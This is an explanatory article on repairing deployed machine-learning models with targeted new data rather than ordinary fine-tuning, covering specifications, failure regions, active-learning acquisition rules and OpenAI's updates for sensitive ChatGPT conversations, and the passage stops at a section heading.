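# Repairing a deployed model with targeted new data, compared with ordinary fine-tuning

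## What repairing a deployed model means

Repairing a deployed model means changing a machine-learning model that people already use so that it stops making one kind of mistake and still does well at what it did well before. Training leaves some faults that appear only when users send kinds of input that nobody tested. One response is to train the model further on whatever data is available. A more deliberate one is to find out where the model fails, obtain new data about those cases, train the model on that data, and then check that the failure is gone and that the model still performs well elsewhere.

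### Training, fine-tuning and testing

A trained model is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. A moderation classifier, for instance, takes a message and returns "allow" or "remove". Developers fit the parameters to examples, and in the simplest setting each example has a label, the answer a person judged correct. The loss is a number that grows as the model's outputs get further from the labels. Training takes a small batch of examples at a time, calculates how the loss would change with each parameter, and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

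Fine-tuning resumes training from the parameters of a finished model. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, describe it as repeatedly adjusting every weight to reduce the error on labelled examples, and they treat it as the conventional repair. Retraining from scratch discards the old parameters and usually uses a larger or corrected dataset. This can be very expensive, and *PRUNE* (2025), a paper on patching neural networks, points out that a method that needs the original training data is useless to someone who got the network from a third party or whose training data are private. Training also has random elements, so the new model may differ drastically from the old one and lack properties that the developer wanted to keep, a risk that Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022) stress in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right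 Past Behind*. *RepTran* (2026), which concerns the transformer networks behind most language models, treats retraining and repair as complementary, with retraining aimed at overall performance when there is enough time and data, and repair aimed at a controlled improvement when there is not.

Developers measure how often a model errs by keeping some labelled examples out of training and counting its mistakes on them. This test set estimates the error rate only on inputs drawn in the same way, which matters for repair. Nusrat and Nusrat give an example from radiotherapy, where a small network decides whether a treatment-planning request needs a physicist's attention. Suppose every training request that broke the dose goal for the jawbone also broke the cap on hot spots. The network can then learn to report a broken jawbone goal whenever it detects a broken hot-spot cap. It will pass every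 test drawn from the same cases but miss requests in which the jawbone goal alone makes the plan impossible.

Labelling costs money, and when examples are chosen at random, most of it goes to cases the model already handles. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples people should label, using a formula or procedure called an acquisition rule. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, used a mixed rule to build OpenAI's moderation classifier. It selected some texts at random, some that the current model scored as likely violations, and some with scores closest to 0.5, where the model was least certain. In each round of their experiment, they scored 500,000 samples of live traffic, sent about 2,000 for labelling and trained a new model on the enlarged set. About 40% of the texts chosen this way contained undesired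 content, against 3.4% of texts chosen at random. These percentages don't measure how well the rule finds the model's errors. A rule can be good at finding rare content and still miss errors, especially where the model is confidently wrong.

### A constructed example

In a hypothetical case, a platform runs a moderation classifier, and users who write in one dialect complain that it removes harmless messages. Messages in that dialect make up 2% of traffic. The classifier errs on 40% of them and on 3% of all other messages, so its overall error rate is 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 3% = 3.74%. A repair then cuts the error rate on the dialect to 10% and leaves the error rate on other messages unchanged.

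| Per 100,000 messages | Messages | Errors before repair | Errors after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dialect | 2,000 | 800 (40%) | 200 (10%) |
| All others | 98,000 | 2,940 (3%) | 2,940 (3%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,740 (3.74%) | 3,140 (3.14%) |

The update removes three quarters of the wrong verdicts on dialect speakers' messages but lowers the overall error by only 0.6 of a percentage point. On a random test of 1,000 messages, that is about six fewer errors, well within the chance variation between such samples. The overall score therefore hardly shows either the failure or the repair, and it can also hide damage. If the same update raised the error on all other messages from 3% to about 3.6%, the overall error would return to its original 3.74%.

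The same proportions determine how many dialect errors a given number of labels will find. A thousand randomly drawn messages include about 20 in the dialect, and the classifier gets about 8 of those wrong. They also include about 29 errors on other messages, but training on those does little to correct the dialect errors. A thousand dialect messages include about 400 dialect errors, fifty times as many as the random sample. This assumes that someone can reliably pick out dialect messages before anyone has labelled them, which may be the hard part in practice.

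Published measurements of real classifiers show milder gaps of the same kind. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used toxicity model scored text in African-American English 1.8 times as toxic on average as text in Standard American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), which reviews such evidence, recounts a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African-American English offensive. In the same study, annotators who learned the likely dialect of a tweet became significantly less likely to call it offensive, so the labels were partly at fault. A platform that bought a thousand new labels for dialect text under its old instructions could therefore teach the classifier the same mistake.

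### The problem stated with two sets

Tanno and colleagues define repair precisely, using two sets of cases. F contains failure cases, which are inputs the model gets wrong, and B contains benchmark cases, on which the model must keep a given level of accuracy. A repair must also make the model answer correctly on F and on similar cases. They compare this with medical treatment, which should cure the complaint without affecting healthy parts of the body.

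Most of the difficulty is in correcting the model "on similar cases". The failures that users report, perhaps a few dozen, are a sample from a much larger failure region, which is the set of inputs on which the model breaks its requirement for a shared reason. Most of these inputs have not yet been seen. Tanno and colleagues say that a repair generalises well if it also corrects the unobserved failures, and that a repair method is efficient if it needs only a few observed failures to do this. They add that a model may fail in several ways at once, and that the developer may want to repair each separately because the consequences differ. The classifier in the example might wrongly remove harmless dialect messages and also miss threats written in the dialect, and a crude correction of one fault would worsen the other.

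To check generalisation, the developer divides the known failures before starting the repair. The repair set is the examples that the developer acquires or chooses for the update. The held-out failure set comes from the same region, and the developer uses it only to test, not to choose data or train. Tanno and colleagues split the misclassified test images this way in their experiments, using one part to guide the repair and the other to measure it. In the dialect example, the platform might train on 700 of the thousand labels and hold back 300, of which the old classifier would have got about 120 wrong.

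Retained behaviour is whatever the model did correctly before the repair and should still do afterwards. Any loss of it, or any new fault, is a side effect of the repair. Accuracy on B is a weak measure of these side effects, because an update that corrects a hundred cases and breaks a hundred others leaves accuracy unchanged. In *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, You, Mo and colleagues (2025) therefore tracked two further quantities. The repair rate is the share of formerly wrong test cases that the model now gets right, and the negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that it used to get right and now gets wrong. They applied 16 methods to image classifiers, with separate data for repair, for selecting the best version and for the final test.

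The two aims conflicted, since the methods that corrected more errors also introduced more new ones. Whole-model methods, mostly retraining or fine-tuning on selected or augmented data, corrected 14.8% of errors on average but caused new errors on 1.94% of test cases. Methods that alter single layers corrected 6.0% of errors and caused new errors on 0.94% of test cases. Only 11 of 63 trials fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering overall accuracy, and 10 of those 11 used whole-model methods. These are modest results on standard image benchmarks, where the "failure" was often just a scattered set of errors. A failure with a single shared cause might be easier to correct, though the study was not designed to test that.

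### The steps in order

A repair starts with a specification, which states what the model must do precisely enough that someone can tell when an output violates it. "Treat dialect speakers fairly" is too vague. "Remove a message only if it threatens or insults someone, whatever dialect it is written in" is more precise, but it still needs worked examples of borderline cases. The developer checks the model against a gold standard, a set of labels or judgements taken as correct, usually from experts or careful annotators. For the constructed classifier, these should come from people who know the dialect.

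The developer then looks for the failure region, starting from complaints and testing inputs less and less like the reported ones until the errors stop. The developer also checks whether new data could help at all. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied vision models that broke when they were moved into a new system, for example because images arrived with their colour channels reversed or because a converter had stored some weights in the wrong order. Although what the models had learned was sound, fine-tuning and similar adaptation methods recovered little of the performance lost to these structural faults, and they lowered the scores of intact models.

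If the fault lies in what the model learned, the developer labels, buys, retrieves or generates examples from the region and updates the model on them. The update often includes replay, which mixes in earlier training examples, or examples the model already gets right, to protect retained behaviour. The developer then tests the model on the held-out failure set and on retained behaviour, and either repeats the process or stops. To decide sensibly when to stop, the developer needs to set thresholds beforehand. In the constructed case, these might be a dialect error rate of at most 10% and a rise in the error rate elsewhere of at most 0.1 percentage points. An update that only just met both thresholds would remove 600 errors per 100,000 messages and add 98.

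OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a large-scale repair in five steps: define the problem, measure it, validate the approach with outside experts, mitigate, and keep measuring and iterating. More than 170 clinicians took part, and their work included writing ideal responses and rating the model's answers. The failures were far rarer than in the dialect example. By the company's estimate, possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in about 0.01% of messages, so a random thousand would most likely contain none. OpenAI therefore also tested on conversations picked because they were likely to go wrong. In an automated evaluation of more than 1,000 such conversations about mental health, the updated model was graded as complying with the desired behaviour 92% of the time, compared with 27% for its predecessor. In live traffic, the company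 estimated 65% to 80% fewer undesired responses across the domains it addressed.

The company produced these figures itself, and it cautions that error rates on hard cases do not represent ordinary traffic. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how exact any gold standard can be. The package included changes to the product as well as further training, so the figures do not isolate the effect of new data. The announcement gives no numbers for how the update affected other conversations, the second of the two sets.

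### Neighbouring methods

Ordinary fine-tuning is continued training on available or randomly drawn data from the task, chosen without regard to where the model fails. A targeted repair can use an identical training procedure and differ only in the choice of data. A fair comparison therefore needs a control run with the same procedure and the same amount of data, but with data not aimed at the failure. Although Nusrat and Nusrat call their method fine-tuning, the 200,000 labelled requests they used to repair all 18 of their flawed networks included the kind of case that the original training had hidden. They acknowledge that the data in effect indicated where the flaw lay. Further training without such cases may not fix the flaw. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) notes that retraining does not always correct the intended defect.

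Fine-tuning only on the reported failures has the opposite problem of being too narrowly targeted. Tanno and colleagues note that it often overfits, meaning that the model fits those examples but loses accuracy on others. Complaints are also one-sided. Users of the constructed platform report the removal of harmless messages, so every reported failure carries the label "allow", and a classifier can get all of them right by allowing every message in the dialect, including threats. A useful repair set must therefore also include real violations in the dialect.

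Markov and colleagues had a related problem when early versions of their classifier marked the bare phrase "black women." as hateful. They wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which became hateful examples when the subject was a demographic group and safe ones when it was an object such as a black blanket. This meant that neither the group nor the insult alone was enough to predict the label. Adding 69,000 of these curated examples raised the average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect detection without false alarms. Since the examples were targeted and also increased the amount of data, we can't tell from this result how much of the gain came from each.

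Some methods update the weights directly, without new training examples. Li and colleagues describe model editing as changing a network's behaviour on a stated target while leaving the rest intact, and some direct repairs are proven correct for stated inputs. In the radiotherapy study, a language model read each network's raw weights alongside the written rules. It identified the broken rule in 16 of the 18 flawed networks and corrected all 16, changing a median of three parameters, whereas fine-tuning changed nearly all the parameters. But most of these networks had only 433 parameters, the rules fitted on a page, and the language model found only one of three hidden triggers, so the result is weak evidence about models with billions of parameters and a vaguer specification. Tanno and colleagues instead erase the influence of harmful training examples.

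In *Model Repair*, Gao and Lafferty (2020) use "model repair" in an unrelated sense, to mean recovering a model's original parameters after noise has corrupted them. A developer with a failing classifier instead wants to change the parameters that training produced.

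## Stating what the model should have done and finding where it fails

A complaint about a deployed model usually concerns one output that one person thought was wrong. To repair the model, the developer needs a rule that also covers outputs nobody has complained about. The developer can then use the rule to look for other failures and work out which belong together.

### Forms a specification can take

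The simplest specification is a set of inputs with expert answers, where an output passes if it matches the expert's answer. For the dialect classifier, this could be a few hundred messages that speakers of the dialect have marked "allow" or "remove". The developer can check outputs only for inputs in the set, so they can use it to estimate an error rate but not to search live traffic for new errors. This kind of specification also works poorly for chatbots, because many different replies to the same message may be acceptable.

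A programmed check works on inputs that nobody has labelled. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) defines a model assertion as any function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where zero means the check found nothing. One example is for a self-driving car with a camera and a LIDAR sensor, which measures distance with laser light. A separate model for each sensor draws boxes around the vehicles it detects, and the assertion counts the LIDAR boxes that overlap no camera box. If the count is above zero, at least one of the models has made a mistake, though the count doesn't show which. In heart monitoring, European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, so another assertion reports an error when a classifier switches from one rhythm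 to another and back within 30 seconds.

Neither check depends on knowing the right answer. Kang and colleagues wrote six assertions for four tasks, none longer than 60 lines of code, and inspected 50 random cases that had triggered each one. Between 88% and 100% of these cases were real model errors, depending on the assertion. In the video task, some of the errors were among the model's most confident detections, so a rule that looks for uncertain outputs would have missed them. But an assertion is only a partial specification, and these percentages don't measure how many errors it fails to catch. If the camera and LIDAR models both miss the same car, for example, their boxes still agree and the assertion isn't triggered.

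Some assertions can also be used to correct labels. If a car appears in the first and third frames of a video but not in the second, the software can add the missing box by averaging the car's position in the other two. Kang and colleagues used labels made this way to train a vehicle detector on 1,000 frames, including 750 that had triggered the flicker check. Its average precision rose from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100, with no new human labels. They compared it only with the original detector, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing those frames rather than from training on any footage from that street.

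A written policy can cover things that are hard to express in code, such as whether a reply encourages a delusion. People or another model then judge whether each output complies with the policy. Using a model makes it easy to repeat a test thousands of times, but the developer has to check its grades against people's. The criterion for passing can also be narrow. OpenAI's "not_unsafe" measure, for example, is the share of responses in which a grading model finds nothing that company policy disallows, so a useless reply could pass.

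The most exact way to state what the model should have done is a formal condition, a logical statement about inputs and outputs that is true or false in each case. The dose goals in the radiotherapy example are close to this. Formal verifiers can sometimes prove that a network satisfies such a condition for every input in a stated range. Kang and colleagues object that for many tasks nobody can write the condition, partly because people disagree about the right output.

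### Learning the specification by asking

Often only the user who reported a failure can recognise it. In *Human-In-The-Loop Automatic Program Repair*, Böhme, Geethal and Pham (2019) assume this for ordinary computer programs. Their system, Learn2Fix, asks the user yes-or-no questions and uses the answers to train a classifier that predicts whether an output is an instance of the bug.

Their main example is a program that takes the lengths of a triangle's three sides, a, b and c, and returns 1 if all are equal (equilateral), 2 if exactly two are equal (isosceles), 3 if none are equal and 4 if the triangle is impossible. The programmer tested for three equal sides by writing "a==b==c". In the C language, this first compares a with b, which gives 1 if they are equal, and then compares that 1 with c. For sides 2, 2 and 2, the program therefore compares 1 with 2, finds them unequal and returns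 "isosceles". For sides 2, 2 and 1, it wrongly returns "equilateral". If o is the output, the program fails exactly when

(a = b and b = c and a ≠ 1 and o = 2) or (a = b and c = 1 and a ≠ 1 and o = 1).

The user doesn't know this formula and has reported only that 2, 2, 2 gave the wrong answer. Learn2Fix tries to recover the condition as follows:

1. It fits a judge to the one reported failure. At this point the judge classifies every case as a failure.
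2. It makes a small change to a known failing input, such as adding 1 to one side, and runs the program on the result.
3. It decides whether the new case is worth a question. If so, it shows the user the input and the output and asks whether the bug is present.
4. It adds the answer to its data, refits the judge and repeats the process until it has used up its allowance of questions.

Starting close to a known failure makes a bug much easier to expose. In the triangle example, three of ten variations on 2, 2, 2 exposed the bug, whereas three integers drawn at random from the full range the computer can store would almost never do so.

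Learn2Fix also tries to avoid asking about cases that pass, since these are common and reveal little about the bug. It always asks the user about a case that the current judge predicts will fail. If the judge predicts a pass, Learn2Fix creates ten variations of the case and trains 20 slightly different judges, adding each variation to the data once with the label "pass" and, separately, once with the label "fail". It asks the user if at least half of these judges predict that the original case fails. Learn2Fix takes this extra step because one more answer could change the predictions of a judge fitted to so few.

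Böhme and colleagues tested this on 552 faulty programs, using a corrected version of each program in place of the user. For the median program, the judge classified 75% of separate test cases correctly after 10 questions and 84% after 30. On failing cases alone, it was right 76% to 80% of the time, and more questions made no significant difference. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when failures are rare, as with the dialect classifier. Some common classifiers the team had also tried scored well above 90% because they had learned to predict that almost every case would pass.

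The user's answers then served as the repair set for an existing tool that rewrites faulty code. With only the reported case, the tool could replace the faulty condition with "a==2", which fixes the case 2, 2, 2 but adds a new bug. With the cases from Learn2Fix, the tool repaired fewer programs than it did with manually written tests, but its patches failed 31% fewer validation tests on average. *Human-In-The-Loop Automatic Program Repair*, the longer journal version by Geethal, Böhme and Pham, replaced the learned formula with a decision tree, a sequence of simple yes-or-no checks. For most programs, the judge was then over 89% accurate after at most 20 questions.

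A developer could use the same loop on a classifier by varying a message that a user complained about and asking whether each new verdict is wrong. But Learn2Fix works only on programs with a fixed number of numerical inputs, where a short formula or tree can often describe the failure. No comparable formula separates harmless dialect from threats in dialect, so these results are at best indirect evidence about neural networks that process text. The judge predicts only whether an output is wrong. That is enough to determine the right answer when the only options are "allow" and "remove", but for a chatbot somebody still has to write a better reply.

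### Wrong and conflicting answers

The user gives only about 20 answers, so each mistake matters. Geethal and colleagues found that wrong answers made the judge less accurate, made Learn2Fix worse at choosing failing cases to ask about, and lowered the quality of its patches. The judges that had worked best had to reproduce every answer exactly, including the wrong ones.

*Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning* (Kapugama, 2025) presents IsoNoise, a method that tries to find these mistakes without rechecking every answer. IsoNoise leaves out one answered case and creates a variation of it, which the existing judge labels. It fits a new judge to the remaining answers plus this variation, then checks whether the new judge's label matches the user's answer for the omitted case. It does this 20 times for each case, and marks the answer as suspect if there are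 more than 15 disagreements. It then fits another judge to only the cases that aren't suspect. The user labels a suspect case again if this judge predicts that it will fail or labels it differently from the user. Whenever the user changes an answer, the process starts again.

On the same 552 programs, IsoNoise identified wrong answers with over 67% accuracy in most cases, and the median number of repeat questions was only slightly higher than the number of wrong answers. It did better on failures that the user labelled as passes (over 70%) than on passes labelled as failures (over 60%). Its accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, because the judge it relies on was learning from more wrong answers.

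Kapugama created the mistakes by reversing correct answers at random points, and assumed that every repeat question received a correct answer. This setup fits a user who occasionally clicks the wrong button better than it fits the annotators in the 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, many of whom called tweets offensive when they didn't know the writer's dialect. Such an annotator would probably give the same answer when asked again. Similar cases would also carry the same wrong label, so the method would have little disagreement to detect. Better instructions or different annotators would probably help more.

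Programmed checks can also find some errors in human labels. Kang and colleagues found such errors by applying their assertions to the labels instead of model outputs, and were surprised by how many groups wanted to use them this way. For example, if annotators label the same car as a car in one frame and a truck in the next, at least one label is wrong.

Experts may also disagree even when none of them has made a mistake, and this may have happened when OpenAI's clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Suppose instead that each response has a correct verdict and that every clinician independently misses it at the same rate, e. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − e)² + e². If they agree 74% of the time, e is about 15%. Even a perfect grader would then match a single clinician's verdicts only about 85% of the time, while a majority of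 three clinicians would be wrong about 6% of the time. This calculation does not apply if the clinicians have different ideas of what a good response is. Asking more clinicians would then only give a more precise measure of how much they disagree, and the developer would have to settle the matter in the policy or leave such cases out of the test.

### From a few failures to a failure region

Once the developer can recognise a failure, they need to find out which failures share a cause. Twenty wrongly removed messages might share a dialect, a topic, or nothing. Sorting them by hand is slow, and categories that make sense to a person may not match the reasons the model fails.

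In *A Principled Approach to Failure Analysis and Model Repairment*, Henn, Sakamoto and colleagues (2021) test whether failures have been grouped into useful types. They split each type into two parts and fine-tune the model on one part, together with an equal share of cases that it already gets right. Learnability is the model's accuracy on the held-out part, and independence is that accuracy minus its average accuracy on the other types. If training on one type gives 90% accuracy on its held-out cases and an average of 30% on the other types, its learnability is 0.9 and its independence is 0.6. Learnability should be high if the failures within a type share a cause, and independence should be high if that cause differs from those of the other types.

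A model can correct a whole group of failures by giving every input the same label. The dialect classifier, for example, could allow everything. Mixing in cases the model already gets right discourages this. For the same reason, Henn and colleagues stop training when accuracy on the cases the model got right before falls below 90%.

They also propose forming the groups automatically. For each failure, they calculate the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change with each of the model's parameters. Failures with similar gradients should need similar corrections, so they compress the gradients and sort them into three to ten clusters. They compared these clusters with other groupings on two tasks: telling malignant from benign tissue in images of colorectal cancer, and finding catheters in ultrasound images of pigs' hearts.

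| How Henn and colleagues grouped the failures | Tissue: learnability | Tissue: independence | Catheters: learnability | Catheters: independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| False alarms and misses | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Human categories (tissue type or image type) | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Similar internal features | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
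| Similar gradients | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.48 |

Random groups had almost no independence, as expected if the measure works. Gradient clusters did best on most measures. They also split failures within a single tissue type into two sets, one with darker and less textured images. One catheter cluster was mainly catheters close to the ultrasound probe, which doctors already knew were difficult. Henn and colleagues conclude that their method can outperform manual inspection, but for catheters it beat the clinicians' categories on independence by 0.02, with standard deviations of more than 0.15. The comparison also somewhat favours gradient clusters, because fine-tuning follows gradients too.

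Repair also worked better on one type of failure at a time. When Henn and colleagues trained a separate tissue model on each type, it corrected 88% to 99% of the held-out failures of that type. A single model trained on all the types at once corrected only 25% to 80%, depending on the type. *Arachne* (2019), which presents a method that searches for small changes to a network's weights, similarly reports better results on errors of a single kind, such as shirts that a model mistook for T-shirts, than on a random mixture. Neither result shows that a developer can repair the types separately and then combine the repairs in one model.

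Correcting the failures also did not always improve the model. The tissue classifier was 91% accurate before repair and 86% accurate on average after repairs that each targeted one type of failure. These repairs lost 9% of the cases the model used to get right, which alone lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points. Correcting every failure of every type could have raised it by only nine.

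High accuracy on held-out failures can also come partly from patterns the model was not meant to use. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images and was trained on its own failures. Its accuracy on held-out failures rose from 10.0% to 82.8%. Every named type improved, with accuracy after training ranging from 66.1% for questions about attributes to 93.0% for questions about spatial relations. When the researchers replaced each image with a black one, the model still answered 47.5% of the question pairs correctly, compared with 1.9% before training, so it had partly learned patterns in how the questions were written. The held-out failures shared those patterns with the repair set. Such a group would appear easy to learn by Henn and colleagues' measure, even though some of what its members shared was only their wording. A developer can detect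 this problem by removing the information the model is supposed to use, as the researchers did with the black images, or by testing on failures from another source.

Further training fixes some kinds of failure more often than others. *The Missing Primitive* (2026) sorts a language model's failures in mathematics by whether the model could find the step it needed and whether it could carry that step out. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model solved 20.4% of the problems where it had been able to carry out the step but not find it, and 6.8% of those where it had been able to do neither. It solved 35.0% of the problems where it had been able to do both but had still failed. The percentages for this last group are all multiples of five, which suggests that it may have contained only about 20 problems, so the exact figure means little. The gap between the first two groups is better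 supported, since it also appeared with two other training methods.

Once developers can describe what a cluster of failures has in common, they can request matching data, for example by asking a hospital for more images of catheters close to the probe. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2021) looks for visual attributes whose presence or absence correlates with poor performance. It takes these attributes from the internal features of a separate model and uses visualisations to help people work out what each feature represents.

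With enough candidate attributes, some will by chance appear to explain the failures. If a developer tests 100 false explanations at the usual 5% threshold, about five will pass. *EvalRx* (2026) turns each proposed explanation into a test a computer can run, corrects for the number of explanations tested, and allows the result to be "inconclusive". It contrasts this method with EvalTree and ErrorMap, two recent tools that find patterns among failures but don't include a check on held-out cases or a repair step.

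### A deployed case: sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI announced a repair to its widely used chatbot. For this repair, the company wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the properties of sensitive conversations and what good and bad responses to them look like. The guides covered three areas: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The taxonomy for emotional reliance distinguishes ordinary engagement from attachment that displaces a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI used the guides to train the model and track its performance.

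Because such conversations are rare, a detector's alarms are also unreliable. Suppose that 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, in line with OpenAI's estimate, and that a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 0.1% of all other messages. It would flag about 1,000 harmless messages, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off between catching cases and raising false alarms, and says that small differences in measurement can change its estimates substantially.

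The clinicians came from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, and the psychiatrists and psychologists among them rated more than 1,800 answers from the new and earlier models. OpenAI published three kinds of results:

| Area | Estimated fall in undesired responses in live traffic | Compliance in automated tests, August to October | Fall in undesired responses as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
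|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

The first two results compare the new model with the August version of GPT-5, and the third compares it with GPT-4o, an older model, so the columns need not agree. But the clinicians' ratings are less favourable than the automated tests. In difficult mental health conversations, clinicians still found 61% as many undesired responses from the new model as from GPT-4o.

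The low August scores partly reflect the choice of test cases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built them around conversations its existing models handled badly. A test made from one model's failures will tend to favour the next model, even if the new one has only replaced those failures with others. OpenAI doesn't say in either document whether it kept the test cases separate from the training data.

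The addendum also gives some evidence about side effects. Scores improved in ten of the eleven older categories of disallowed content and fell slightly in the other, extremism, from 0.933 to 0.925. On a set of about 4,000 factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. The changes are small, and OpenAI doesn't attribute them to the work on sensitive conversations. The addendum includes no test of whether the model became too cautious, for instance by directing someone in an ordinary bad mood to a crisis line.

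OpenAI then added the mental health and emotional reliance tests to its standard checks before each release. It reported that the next model tested, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse on mental health than the October model but better than the August one. The tests therefore showed that part of the repair was lost when a new model replaced the old one. People outside the company can't examine the tests closely. The software developer Simon Willison complained that OpenAI revealed almost nothing about what they contain beyond the category names.

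The failure region also turned out to be larger than the October tests suggested. OpenAI had then estimated that its models were over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that further changes had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. A score can rise by 50% only if it starts at 67% or less, so the newer tests must have included failures that the earlier ones missed, unless the models had become much worse in the meantime. Some of the new cases involved requests that seemed harmless on their own and were worrying only in light of earlier messages or an earlier conversation.

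A grader that scores each conversation separately would pass many of these responses. OpenAI trained the model further and added a component that writes short, temporary notes about signs of danger and makes them available to the model in later conversations. With both changes, safe responses across separate conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. This time the company also tested ordinary chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes.

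## Choosing which cases to send for labelling

A developer who has roughly located a failure region usually has far more unlabelled cases than they can afford to label. An acquisition rule scores each case, and the developer sends the highest-priority ones to annotators. The developer usually works in rounds, as OpenAI did with its moderation classifier, and retrains the model after each batch until the budget runs out.

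### Common acquisition rules

Most rules use the probabilities the model assigns to the possible labels. *Towards Efficient Active Learning in NLP via Pretrained Representations* (Vysogorets and Gopal, 2024) gives formulas for most of the rules below. In the table, p₁ is a case's largest probability, p₂ is its second largest, and H is the entropy of its probabilities. H is zero when the model gives one label a probability of 1 and highest when it gives all labels the same probability.

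| Rule | Score | The rule picks the case with |
|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 1 − p₁ | the highest score |
| Entropy | H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ | the highest score |
| Margin | p₁ − p₂ | the lowest score |
| Disagreement (BALD) | H of several models' average prediction, minus the average H of their separate predictions | the highest score |
| Coverage (core-set) | distance to the nearest labelled case | the highest score |

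These rules can rank the same cases differently. Suppose a moderation classifier assigns probabilities to "allow", "hide" and "remove", giving 50%, 49% and 1% for one message and 40%, 30% and 30% for another. The margin rule picks the first message, because its top two verdicts are 1 percentage point apart, compared with 10 for the second. Entropy picks the second message (1.57 bits against 1.07), and so does least confidence. With only two labels, all three rules produce the same ranking.

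A prediction of 50% can also mean that the message is borderline, in which case the model may learn little from a label. BALD tries to set such cases aside by comparing several versions of the model, for example copies of one network with different random parts switched off. Its score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. If every version gives "remove" a probability of 50%, both entropies are 1 bit and the score is zero. If half the versions give 95% and half give 5%, the average prediction is still 50%, but each version's own entropy is only 0.29 bits. The score is then 0.71 bits, and a label would show which versions are wrong.

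Annotators usually work in batches, and the hundred highest-scoring messages may be near copies. BatchBALD scores the batch as a whole, so a second copy adds little to the total. The core-set rule picks the case farthest from every labelled one in the model's internal representation, treats that case as labelled, and repeats, without using the model's predictions. This spreads the labels widely, but it can also select unusual cases that have nothing to do with the failure.

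### Mistakes the model is confident about

If the dialect classifier gives "remove" a probability of 97% on a harmless message, the entropy is only 0.19 bits. If enough unlabelled messages score near 50% to use up the labelling budget, an uncertainty rule will never send that message to an annotator. Selecting messages on which versions of the classifier disagree won't help either if all the versions learned from the same biased labels, because they will make the same mistake with the same confidence.

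*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple example to show when uncertainty does identify useful cases to label. If a classifier is trained only on red squares and blue circles, the data don't settle whether it should sort by colour or shape. If its internal features represent both, a blue square should produce a divided prediction, and labelling that square will settle the question. A classifier that has learned only colour will label the blue square confidently, so uncertainty won't identify it as a case to send for labelling.

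To find mistakes that the model makes with high confidence, a developer needs information beyond the model's own probabilities. This can come from programmed checks such as those of Kang and colleagues, labels for randomly chosen cases, or user complaints. Learning theory gives some idea of how useful a single complaint can be.

### The best case: a threshold on a line

Suppose every message has a score between 0 and 1, the scores are evenly spread, and the right policy is to remove every message that scores at or above an unknown threshold. A classifier with the wrong threshold misclassifies the messages between its threshold and the right one, so its error rate is the distance between the two. The developer wants an error rate of at most e.

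With n randomly drawn labels, the nearest labelled messages on either side of the true threshold are each about 1/n away on average. The labels don't determine where the threshold lies between these two messages, so the remaining error is of order 1/n. Reaching an error of e therefore takes on the order of 1/e labels, or about 1,000 for e = 0.001.

Binary search needs far fewer labels. The developer first labels a message whose score is 0.5. If the right verdict is "remove", the threshold is at or below 0.5, and otherwise it is above. The developer then labels a message in the middle of the remaining half, and so on. After k labels the remaining interval has length 1/2ᵏ, so it takes about log₂(1/e) labels to shrink it to e. Ten labels are enough for e = 0.001, because 1/1,024 is just below 0.001.

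A developer repairing a deployed model rarely has to search the whole line. If they know that the deployed threshold is within 0.05 of the right one, they can start with an interval of length 0.1, and seven labels shrink it below 0.001. Placing the new threshold in the middle of the remaining interval saves one label, so the short interval needs six labels and the full line needs nine.

Knowing where the failure is also helps random labelling. If the developer draws messages at random from the short interval only, they need on the order of 100 labels instead of 1,000. In this example, that knowledge reduces the number of labels by about 900 for random labelling but only three for binary search. A clever acquisition rule therefore saves fewer labels once the developer has located the failure well.

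### The bad case: a small interval in an unknown place

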